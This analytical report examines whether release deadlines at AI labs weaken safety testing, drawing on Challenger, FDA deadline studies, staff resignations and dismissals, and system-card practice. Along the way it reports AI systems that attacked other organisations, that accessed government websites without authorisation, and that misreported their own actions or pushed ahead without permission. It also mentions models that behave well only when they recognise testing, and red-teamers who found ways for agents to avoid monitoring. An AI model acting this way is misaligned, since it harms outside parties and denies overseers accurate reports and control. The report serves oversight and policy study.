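Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave a more general account in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He described work as having three boundaries. Past the first, costs are so high that the organisation fails financially. Past the second, the work is too heavy for people to keep up, and past the third, it is unsafe. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier methods, so both gradually move the work towards the third boundary, even if nobody decides to take a dangerous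 risk.

Rasmussen added that this boundary is hard to see in a system with several layers of protection, because one shortcut usually has no visible effect while the other layers work. In a safety evaluation, one team might skip checking its grader by hand because red teamers will test the model anyway. The red teamers might test only an early snapshot because automated tests will cover the final one. Each choice is reasonable if the other team does its part in full.

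Both accounts are easier to apply after an accident than before one, because until something goes wrong it can be hard to tell whether a team dropped a useless test or an essential one. Outsiders can still check whether the team wrote down why it accepted a warning sign and what further evidence would change its mind.

### What OpenAI's staff said in 2026

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before OpenAI's models attacked other organisations in July. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures afterwards, according to Business Standard, which reprinted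 part of the story.

Reporters saw the emails themselves, so this evidence depends less on memory than most interviews do. It also connects a safety decision directly to a release date. But the emails were about monitoring models during tests, and they do not show that executives shortened a test or influenced its result. The headline is also a little unfair, because the executives did answer the warning, although they did not act on it.

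According to Yang Liang's (2026) Chinese summary of the article for the website DoNews, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company took every safety report seriously, had internal channels for raising concerns, and recognised that it needed to improve faster. Employees said the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions. Joshua Saxe of the security company Abundant Security thought OpenAI's defences were what one would expect from a laboratory that had grown very fast and was more intent on beating competitors than on strengthening its systems.

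Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that early signs of misbehaviour in May did not stop the evaluations that led to the July incident, and that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have responded sooner. This would be normalisation of deviance if staff had come to see such signs as routine, but they may instead have misjudged something new or thought that stopping would cause too long a delay. The two employees who sent the emails still saw the danger.

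Staff had made similar complaints for years. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* cites a Reuters report, based on five people familiar with the company, that employees had raised concerns before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. The repetition makes it less likely that these were one person's grievances, but these reports don't show how many concerns OpenAI resolved privately.

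#### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, according to the Chinese technology site ifanr (2026), and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In October he explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned after three and a half years. He described his colleagues as careful and hard-working, but said OpenAI was not taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

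Robinson wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and enough layers of backup that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He argues that new rules and laws will not be enough, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). His argument deserves attention because he led the drafting of OpenAI's own rules, and it fits Vaughan's finding that people can follow procedures and still drift into danger.

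In the passages these articles quote, Robinson describes the pace only in general terms and does not identify a launch at which OpenAI skipped a test or lost a finding. His account is good evidence about working conditions, but it cannot establish whether a particular system card is wrong. ifanr also reports that online commenters have complained that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they own. This is a fair point about their motives, but it has little bearing on whether the launches were rushed.

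OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures could reduce the danger, but they do not address Robinson's complaint that launches are too close together.

Twelve launches without a catastrophe would not have been much reassurance either. By the same formula as for the shuttle, they would rule out only a risk above about 22% per launch, with 95% confidence. The formula also assumes the risk stays the same, but each new model is usually more capable than the last.

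#### The three dismissed researchers

Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during an outside investigation of the July incident, and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information.

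In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press and describe their contacts with outsiders as part of their jobs. They write that internal policies for the investigation were "being developed in real time". Wang's case was different in that she had received access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she later opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes, according to the letter.

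*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons for the firings. Korbak said managers told him, but not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

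The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it could not publish, and the three researchers have an interest in defending themselves. According to ifanr, Joshua Achiam, who had left the company in July, argued that it mattered what kind of information the researchers had allegedly mishandled. Employees who do not know this cannot tell what conduct to avoid, and a cautious person may stop talking to outside evaluators, which would weaken safety evidence even if every dismissal was justified.

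The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Clear written rules would help regardless of which account is correct, because a tester could then share a worrying result without guessing whether they might lose their job for it.

Whether safety teams have enough standing is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies disbanding it.

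### When companies did delay

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had found problems in testing. The company had planned to release the model in October, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more often dishonest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

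This is the clearest case of internal safety results stopping a planned OpenAI launch. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company could compare it with its predecessor on the same kinds of behaviour, which probably gave researchers a stronger argument than testers had in 2025, when their concern was that GPT-4o felt slightly off.

But the circumstances were unusual. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company had already slowed its training in August. Another incident would have seriously harmed a company under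 that much scrutiny, and OpenAI could keep selling its previous model during the delay. The case shows that researchers' findings can stop a launch, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen when a company is under less scrutiny and a competitor is about to release a better model.

Governments can also slow a release. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 and to approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

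Anthropic announced its own delays on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

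Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it is better evidence than OpenAI's delay that a company is willing to slow down without a crisis. But he was campaigning for legislation at the time, and a company that asks for rules has reason to show that it can operate under them. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Six weeks may still be valuable to the people building tests if managers let them spend the time on that work.

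Outsiders hear about a delay mainly when a company chooses to announce it. A safety team may get an extra week before some launches and be refused one before others without the public hearing about it, so outsiders cannot tell from the known cases how often either happens.

### What could protect testing from a launch date

An employee with a concern is in a stronger position if they don't have to win an argument in the last week before launch to delay the release. Several arrangements might help, and they differ in an important way in who can override them.

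| Protection | Example | Who can remove or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold set in advance | OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks | The developer |
| Reserved time | Anthropic's 14-day wait before research use | Anthropic |
| Separate approval | Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board | Microsoft |
| Evaluators inside the laboratory | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | OpenAI, by ending their access |
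| Audit required by law | Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Legislators |

No published study compares how much these protections improve safety evidence, so any ranking depends on how they have worked in individual cases.

A threshold gives an employee something to cite when raising a concern, much as the fairness checklist was meant to do. Thiokol's engineers proposed their 53°F limit the night before the launch, when everyone knew it would affect the decision to launch. If NASA had agreed to that limit months earlier, its managers would have had to argue for an exception. A threshold protects employees less if the developer can reinterpret it, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates. California's SB 53 makes reinterpretation somewhat harder, but developers can still rewrite their frameworks between launches.

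Reserved time would help most with work that computing power cannot speed up. Amodei has proposed a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Suppose 12 experts each try twice a day to get dangerous help from the model, and none succeeds. The table shows the highest success rate for such attempts that is still consistent with that result at 95% confidence.

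| Waiting period | Working days | Attempts | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10 | 240 | 1.2% |
| 60 days | about 43 | about 1,030 | 0.3% |
| 90 days | about 64 | about 1,540 | 0.2% |

These waits restrict how a company uses a model in its own research. The company could still release the model to customers on the first day unless another rule prevented it, and it could leave its testers idle or move them to another project. A rule meant to protect safety evidence would have to specify which tests the team must complete before release.

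Separate approval means the team that wants to launch has to do the persuading. At Microsoft, a team cannot launch until the Deployment Safety Board agrees. How much the board's approval protects testing depends on how often it refuses or delays a product. The reviewers' presence when the decision is made also matters. NASA had a safety organisation, but nobody invited its staff to the call on the eve of the Challenger launch.

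Outside evaluators working inside a laboratory can find things that no system card would mention. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes three weeks that two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent testing how OpenAI monitors its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The researchers could not stop a launch, but their findings led to this change, which the two employees' emails apparently had not done.

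OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and the company has since said it stands by this. The arrangement depends on OpenAI's continued consent and on staff feeling free to speak to the evaluators, and the dismissals could make them less willing to do so.

State laws give outsiders firmer rights, though mostly after the fact. California requires incident reports within 15 days and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Whistleblower protection makes it safer to report a dangerous model but doesn't give the person who reports it the power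 to delay its release.

Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such state requirement. Developers now release several models a year, so an annual audit will usually come too late to affect a particular launch. Its main benefit may be that managers who want to drop a test know an auditor could later ask why.

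Amodei's proposals would add mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the established companies. That is a reasonable worry if only the richest companies can afford to comply, although limiting the rules to frontier developers would reduce it.

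How much such a law helps testers will depend on who bears the burden of proof. Under a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Officials would then be in the position of Thiokol's engineers, who had to prove danger with incomplete evidence and little time. The burden would fall on the developer instead if a model had to stay off the market until an independent evaluator confirmed that the agreed tests were complete. Unfinished tests would then delay the release without any employee having to take the personal risk of asking for a delay.

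## How well is it shown that deadlines weaken safety evidence?

A rule that delayed a model's release until its tests were complete would be worthwhile only if the extra time improved the evidence. Critics of rushed launches usually assume that it would. This assumption holds only if deadlines shorten the checking, people who check for less time miss more, and some of what they miss matters to safety. Most of the research comes from outside frontier laboratories, so its findings must also apply inside them.

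### Do deadlines shorten the checking?

Testing is especially vulnerable to deadlines because it comes near the end of a project. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers and concluded that time pressure usually begins with a bad estimate of how long the work will take. If programming overruns and the release date stays the same, testers have less time. In one survey the review covered, 75% of 226 respondents named time pressure as an obstacle to reviewing software. In a study of eight failed projects, aggressive delivery dates had led teams to skip quality checks in six.

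The evidence from frontier laboratories consists of individual cases, such as when OpenAI allowed one week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks. Launch dates almost certainly compress safety work sometimes, but outsiders don't know how often, or how far automation made up for the lost time.

Setting time aside does not always delay a release. One large software company in the review added buffer periods to its calendar, when programmers stopped writing code and assessed the project. Teams with these buffers kept to their schedules better and met their release dates.

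### Do hurried testers miss more?

Experiments make it easier to isolate the effect of time because researchers can choose who has to hurry. In one experiment described by Kuutila and colleagues, people who tested software by hand under time pressure found fewer faults each but more faults per hour. The experimenters calculated that several hurried testers working separately could together find about as many faults with 59% less effort, or 71% more faults with the same effort, although someone would have to sort out the duplicates.

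Suppose a tester with one day has a 30% chance of noticing a particular fault. If five such testers work independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one will notice it. But if the fault appears only after three days of continuous use, all five will miss it. A laboratory can therefore make up for some lost time by hiring more red teamers, but they will still miss problems that take longer to appear than the time each tester has.

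Some work does not speed up under time pressure. In an experiment on writing database queries, hurried participants worked no faster and got fewer queries right. The experimenters thought people had no good way to speed up the task. Teams running uplift trials probably have no good way to speed them up either.

Among studies that measured real outcomes, Kuutila and colleagues count nine in which time pressure reduced quality and three in which it improved it. This tally makes the evidence look firmer than it is, because it counts the direction of each result even when the result is statistically weak. One of the nine has a p-value of 0.4, meaning that a difference at least that large would turn up about 40% of the time if pressure had no effect. The three contrary results are also weak, since two are very close to no effect and the third is a simple correlation that does not account for other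 differences between projects.

One study of distributed software teams found 47% more expected defects at the highest level of pressure than at the lowest. It measured pressure by how many tasks people were handling at once, so the result may reflect distraction as well as hurry. Other studies found that moderate pressure made teams faster and heavier pressure slowed them down. Hurried testers probably miss more, but how much more depends heavily on the task.

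### Why extra time may not prevent shortcuts

Robert Austin of Harvard Business School argued in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001) that adding slack to a schedule, as managers often do when they worry about shortcuts, does not always prevent them. He based this on a mathematical model of developers who care about quality but also fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers.

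In the version Derek Jones describes, two developers may each face a deadline they cannot meet with good work. A developer who asks for more time expects to look less worthy of promotion, while taking a shortcut avoids that but may cause trouble for the project later. Each developer's best choice depends partly on what the other does.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why slack can fail. Suppose that asking for more time costs a developer 10 points if nobody else asks, but only 2 if a colleague asks too, because the developer no longer stands out. A shortcut costs 5 points. If the chance that the colleague asks is *q*, the expected cost of asking is

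10(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 10 − 8*q*.

Asking is the better choice only if *q* is above 0.625. Suppose managers have added so much slack that only one deadline in ten is impossible. Even if the colleague asks for help whenever it is needed, *q* is only 0.1 and asking loses the developer 9.2 points, so the developer takes the shortcut. If nine deadlines in ten are impossible and the colleague still asks whenever help is needed, the loss falls to 2.8 points and the developer asks too.

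Austin concluded that managers could eliminate shortcuts by setting aggressive deadlines and accepting that people will miss them. The headline of INFORMS's announcement, *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), leaves out the need to accept missed deadlines, and following the advice without that condition could do a lot of harm. Even in the example, if the colleague always takes shortcuts, a person who asks loses the full 10 points however tight the deadlines are, so a team can get stuck taking shortcuts.

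*Impact of time pressure on software quality*, by Basten, Müller and colleagues, describes its two laboratory experiments as the first empirical test of this model, which had been available for years. The model is more useful for its reasoning about incentives than as evidence of how large the effect is. If a safety team is the only group that ever asks to delay a launch, adding two weeks to the schedule may not make its members more willing to ask for a third.

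### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug regulation offers much better data than AI does, with hundreds of dated decisions and years of records of patient outcomes. A 1992 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) target dates for reviewing new drugs, and the agency could lose fees paid by drug companies if it missed too many of those dates. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before the target dates later had more safety problems. FDA officials challenged the data, and the researchers published a correction.

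Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with data from a longer period. They first showed that the law had changed the timing of FDA drug approvals. For priority drugs, which have a six-month deadline, the approval rate among drugs still under review was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before the law, and when the deadline for standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the peak in their approvals moved too.

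The researchers then examined the later history of 337 drugs. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs. The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high, but this estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 1.5 to 32. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, the central estimate would imply about 12% of the near-deadline drugs, but anything from 3% to 40% would fit the data.

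One objection is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they would tend to reach the deadline, and they might have caused more problems however carefully the FDA had examined them. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and its priority status. They also found similar results when they compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved after a comparable time in review before the law existed. Those earlier drugs should have been about as difficult, so the comparison answers much of the objection. It doesn't answer all of it, because doctors and regulators had become better at detecting side effects in the meantime.

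The harm may come from the last stage of the review, when officials finalize the dose and warnings on a drug's label. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that deadlines encouraged them to rush this work. A drug that deserved approval could still injure people if its label was rushed. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before a committee of outside experts. An AI laboratory that chooses a model's safeguards in the final week before launch takes a similar risk, even if it is right to release the model.

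Other studies have mixed results. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) supports the link with deadlines. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) found no link in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings …*. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues) compared the periods before and after the law.

| Study | Drugs | Comparison | Result |
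|---|---|---|---|
| *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* | 222, approved 2001–2010 | Near the deadline or at other times | 1.9 times the rate of safety events near the deadline |
| Schick and colleagues | 219, submitted from late 1997 and launched before 2010 | Near the deadline or at other times | No association with boxed warnings or withdrawals |
| Begosh and colleagues | Approved before or after the 1992 law | The two periods | No significant difference in boxed warnings |

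According to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, Schick and colleagues looked at how close to its target date the FDA approved each drug, so their study challenges Carpenter's finding fairly directly. Two of Schick's colleagues, Clark Nardinelli and Michael Lanthier, had also signed the FDA's challenge in 2008, so each side had an earlier position to defend.

The study by Schick and colleagues included only 11 withdrawals and 30 drugs with new boxed warnings. If 40% of the drugs won approval near a deadline, and this tripled their risk of withdrawal, a simple test with 11 withdrawals would detect the difference less than half the time. The study's failure to find a difference in withdrawals is therefore weak evidence that there is none. With 30 boxed warnings, the same test would detect a tripled risk about 90% of the time, so the result for warnings is evidence against an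 effect as large as Carpenter's central estimate, though the true effect could be smaller.

Begosh and colleagues' result doesn't rule out harm from deadlines, because the 1992 law also paid for more reviewers. Staff numbers at the FDA's drug centre more than doubled between 1981 and 2005. The extra reviewers may have prevented as many problems as the deadlines caused. Similarly, an AI company that shortens its testing periods while enlarging its safety team could end up with evidence no worse than before.

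Speed itself may not be the danger. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of later safety events, presumably because the FDA can decide quickly when the evidence is clear. Ranking AI launches by the length of their testing periods would have the same problem, since an easy model may need little testing. HealthDay reports that only three of the 123 safety events were withdrawals, so most of the evidence in this study concerns new warnings.

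### Drugs approved in December

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) avoids part of this difficulty by studying dates that have little to do with how hard a drug is to review. Many regulators apparently preferred to finish reviews before the new year, though no law required it. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% in the paper's sample from Europe and Asia, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West.

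Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The European estimate is clearly above zero, but the 95% range for the American estimate just reaches zero. December drugs had even more reports in years when regulators approved an unusually large share of their drugs that month. In the United States, an increase of nine percentage points in that share was associated with about 10% more reports per drug.

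US drugs whose review was due to end in December, based on when the company applied, were no riskier than others. This suggests that companies were not timing weak applications to reach tired reviewers. Drugs approved in December were also no more novel than others, and Cohen and colleagues saw no sign that regulators had saved their hardest cases for the end of the year. These checks make hurried review a more convincing explanation than the 20% figure alone does.

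The weakest part of the study is its measure of harm, which relies on reports from doctors, patients and companies of adverse effects they suspect a drug caused. A popular drug will attract more reports because more people take it, although allowing for market size did not change the American results. The researchers also estimated that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but this assumes that the drugs caused the reported deaths, which such reports cannot establish. They could not measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner.

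Tiredness alone doesn't explain why regulators would lean towards approving drugs, since rejecting them also clears the desk. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators lean this way because everyone can count approvals, while harm may take years to appear and nobody sees the injuries that a rejection prevented. Managers at an AI company can likewise see a launch more easily than the harm it causes or the harm a delay prevents, and they also earn money from launching.

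Based on the drug research, deadlines probably cause some harm. Estimates range from 20% more reported side effects to several times the odds of a serious safety action, but the larger estimates are less certain.

### Does what testers miss matter?

A missed fault in an AI model affects safety only if finding it would have led someone to act differently. For example, a mistake about whether Opus 4.6 had crossed Anthropic's research threshold would have done limited damage, because the required safeguards were already largely in place.

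Suppose deadlines cut a useful test before 30 of every 100 launches. The full test would have revealed a serious problem in three of those 30 cases, and managers would have acted on two of the three. Deadlines would then have worsened the decision in two launches out of 100. That could be intolerable if one of the two models helped someone make a weapon, but most people who worked on the launches would honestly remember that nothing had gone wrong.

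OpenAI's response to two employees who warned about poor monitoring is the closest public example of a hurried decision followed by harm. Months after the warnings, the company's models attacked other organisations. This order of events fits the argument well, but it does not prove that the monitoring the employees wanted would have caught the attacks in time.

### Are frontier laboratories different?

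*A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined 50 interview and survey studies of product teams, involving more than 4,758 practitioners. It found that teams often neglected to test whole systems and had no standard way to assess safety. Teams also lacked people with the right skills and found it hard to predict how long the work would take. The difficulty of predicting time matters most here, because bad estimates are the usual source of time pressure.

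Unlike most of these teams, frontier laboratories employ safety specialists, publish thresholds, and can pay for outside experts and enormous amounts of computing power. The software experiments suggest that paying for more testers can make up for some of the lost time. A laboratory with a written threshold is also less likely to forget a test altogether than a product team that never decided what to measure.

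The laboratories also have disadvantages. They release models close together, and a delay may let a rival move ahead. They look for dangers that are rarer and harder to recognise than a chatbot's patronising tone, so they need more checking than an ordinary team to reach the same confidence. Unlike drug regulators, they judge their own products, which gives them a stronger reason to accept a doubtful result.

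In an ethnographic study summarised by Kuutila and colleagues, Leslie Perlow and her co-researchers followed an internet start-up for 19 months as it grew from four students into a company worth $125 million and then went bankrupt. Quick decisions helped it grow, and the growth convinced managers that they had to decide even faster. Eventually they ignored valid objections because they cared more about deciding quickly than deciding correctly. The start-up wasn't testing dangerous technology and had far less money than OpenAI or Anthropic, but the pressure came from the same belief that a slower company would lose.

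Direct observation of this kind would be the best way to find out whether frontier laboratories behave like product teams. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI, and others have interviewed staff at Google about their data, but neither group set out to record how a team chose, shortened or dropped its tests as a launch approached. For now, we can only infer how laboratories behave from their similarity to product teams. That inference is reasonably strong about the habits of people who work to a deadline, but weak about how much a laboratory's extra resources make up for those habits.

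### Other reasons the evidence may be weak

Immature methods could explain many of the same failures. OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and two more weeks would not have produced one. Most of the product teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had results they could not act on, and a later launch alone would not solve that problem either.

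More time would not fix tests that have become too easy, such as the tests of research ability that Opus 4.6 passed. It also would not help much when a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested.

These explanations are partly related to time pressure. People need months to build a harder test, or a way to study a model that recognises when it is being tested. If the same staff have to prepare a new launch every few weeks, they may never get those months, even if each launch allows enough time to run the existing tests. A short delay to one release would do little to fix this, though releasing less often over a year might help a lot. People can easily confuse the two kinds of delay when they argue publicly about rushed testing.

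Staff may also exaggerate or understate the role of deadlines in their testimony. Someone who resigns over safety has a reason to remember the worst launches, while current employees have reasons to describe their employer generously, including their pay, shares and wish to keep working with their colleagues.

Outsiders could try to separate these explanations using the method of Cohen and colleagues. Companies sometimes time a model's launch to coincide with a conference or a rival's announcement, and such dates have little to do with how difficult the model is to test. A researcher could check whether these models later had more safety problems than others, but there are too few launches to detect a difference reliably. If serious problems later emerged in 10% of unhurried releases and 20% of hurried ones, the researcher would need about 400 launches, half of each kind, for an 80% chance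 of detecting the difference.

A laboratory could learn more from a single experiment in which it trains a model to have several hidden faults and gives it to two similar teams, one with a week to find them and the other with six. If the team with six weeks found many more of the faults, the laboratory would know what its usual schedule was causing it to miss. If both teams missed the same faults, the laboratory would need better methods more urgently than a later launch date.

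## Judging a safety result that a laboratory reports

Outsiders cannot run that experiment, so they have to judge a laboratory's safety evidence mainly from its system cards. They need to know what a card is likely to omit and how far to trust a reassuring result when details are missing.

### What system cards leave out

Many developers disclose very little. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had added questions and companies, so the fall does not prove that individual firms became more secretive. The index also covers matters other than safety, such as training data. The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, gives more direct evidence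 about safety testing. It examined 30 agent products and found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish far more than this, but their cards mostly omit how staff did the work, such as when each test took place, how many versions of a model the company tried, and who objected. In 2025 McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers. Developers who follow it explain how they built and graded a test and how they elicited the model's abilities.

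An omission is informative only if developers normally report the missing result. Suppose that 10% of models are unsafe, and that developers publish the result of a certain test for 90% of safe models and 50% of unsafe ones. If a developer omits the result, the chance that its model is unsafe rises to about 36%. If developers instead publish the result for only 30% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, an omission raises the chance to only about 11%. Hiding a bad result by omitting it therefore becomes harder as more companies routinely report the test.

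Some developers have published model or system cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It had told TechCrunch that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its card in August. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, which should make late or missing documentation rarer.

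Companies also correct their cards after release. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also updated its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the group's latest report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September. Six days later, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests staff had built after training the model, and expanded its discussion of what the tests could not establish. On 22 September it corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. Mistakes like these are to be expected when people write in a hurry, but a company that never corrects a card may not be looking for errors.

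Outside opinions in a card can be out of date by the time the card is published. When Anthropic published the Mythos 5.2 card, METR had already finished a later assessment of AI research at the company, based on much more internal information. METR's summary in the card referred readers to that assessment instead.

### Reporting as a ritual

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described a more general problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Power argued that auditors often checked an organisation's quality-control systems instead of the quality of its work, because systems leave records that an outsider can inspect. Organisations then put effort into producing good records. Audits could become "rituals of verification", which reassure people but give them little information about the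 work.

A company can make a system card look thorough by filling many pages with expected passes, even without a good test for the danger that matters most. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), Mowshowitz (2026) skipped many items that he said have to be there in case something goes wrong but "look exactly the way you would expect". Routine results are still worth publishing, since an investigator may need them after an accident.

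However, the laboratories' cards do contain results that a report published only for show would have left out. In the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic called its decision on novel biological and chemical weapons "much less clear" than for earlier models, and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In the summary of its Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reported that the model, when tested as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated. Outsiders can challenge a company's conclusions largely because it publishes admissions like these. Disclosing a weakness does not by itself reduce the danger, so a reader should also check what the company did about each one.

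### Eight questions to ask about a result

The order of these questions matters because a poor answer to an early one can make the later ones irrelevant. If a card lacks the answer to a question, the reader should treat that answer as unknown rather than bad.

1. Which snapshot did the testers use, and with which safeguards? Some evidence even comes from a different model. In July 2026, Anthropic based its view of Opus 5's alignment risk partly on its "very low" rating for Fable 5. By 1 September it was rating the risk from its newest model as "low" instead.

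2. Who ran the test, and how long did they have? It also matters who controlled the wording of the result. For Mythos 5.1, METR drafted its own summary under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

3. How hard did the testers try to draw out the ability or behaviour? For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which most people use, and its capability tests at the highest. Both choices make sense, but the safety scores then reveal little about how the model behaves when it reasons for a long time.

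4. How did anyone check the grader? A good answer gives its error rates in both directions and includes a sample of the outputs it passed.

5. Did the developer fix the threshold before seeing the result? In a biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but asked what higher number would have counted as crossing it.

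6. How many runs were there, and how many versions or repeats could the developer choose from? Even with no failures in *n* independent runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*.

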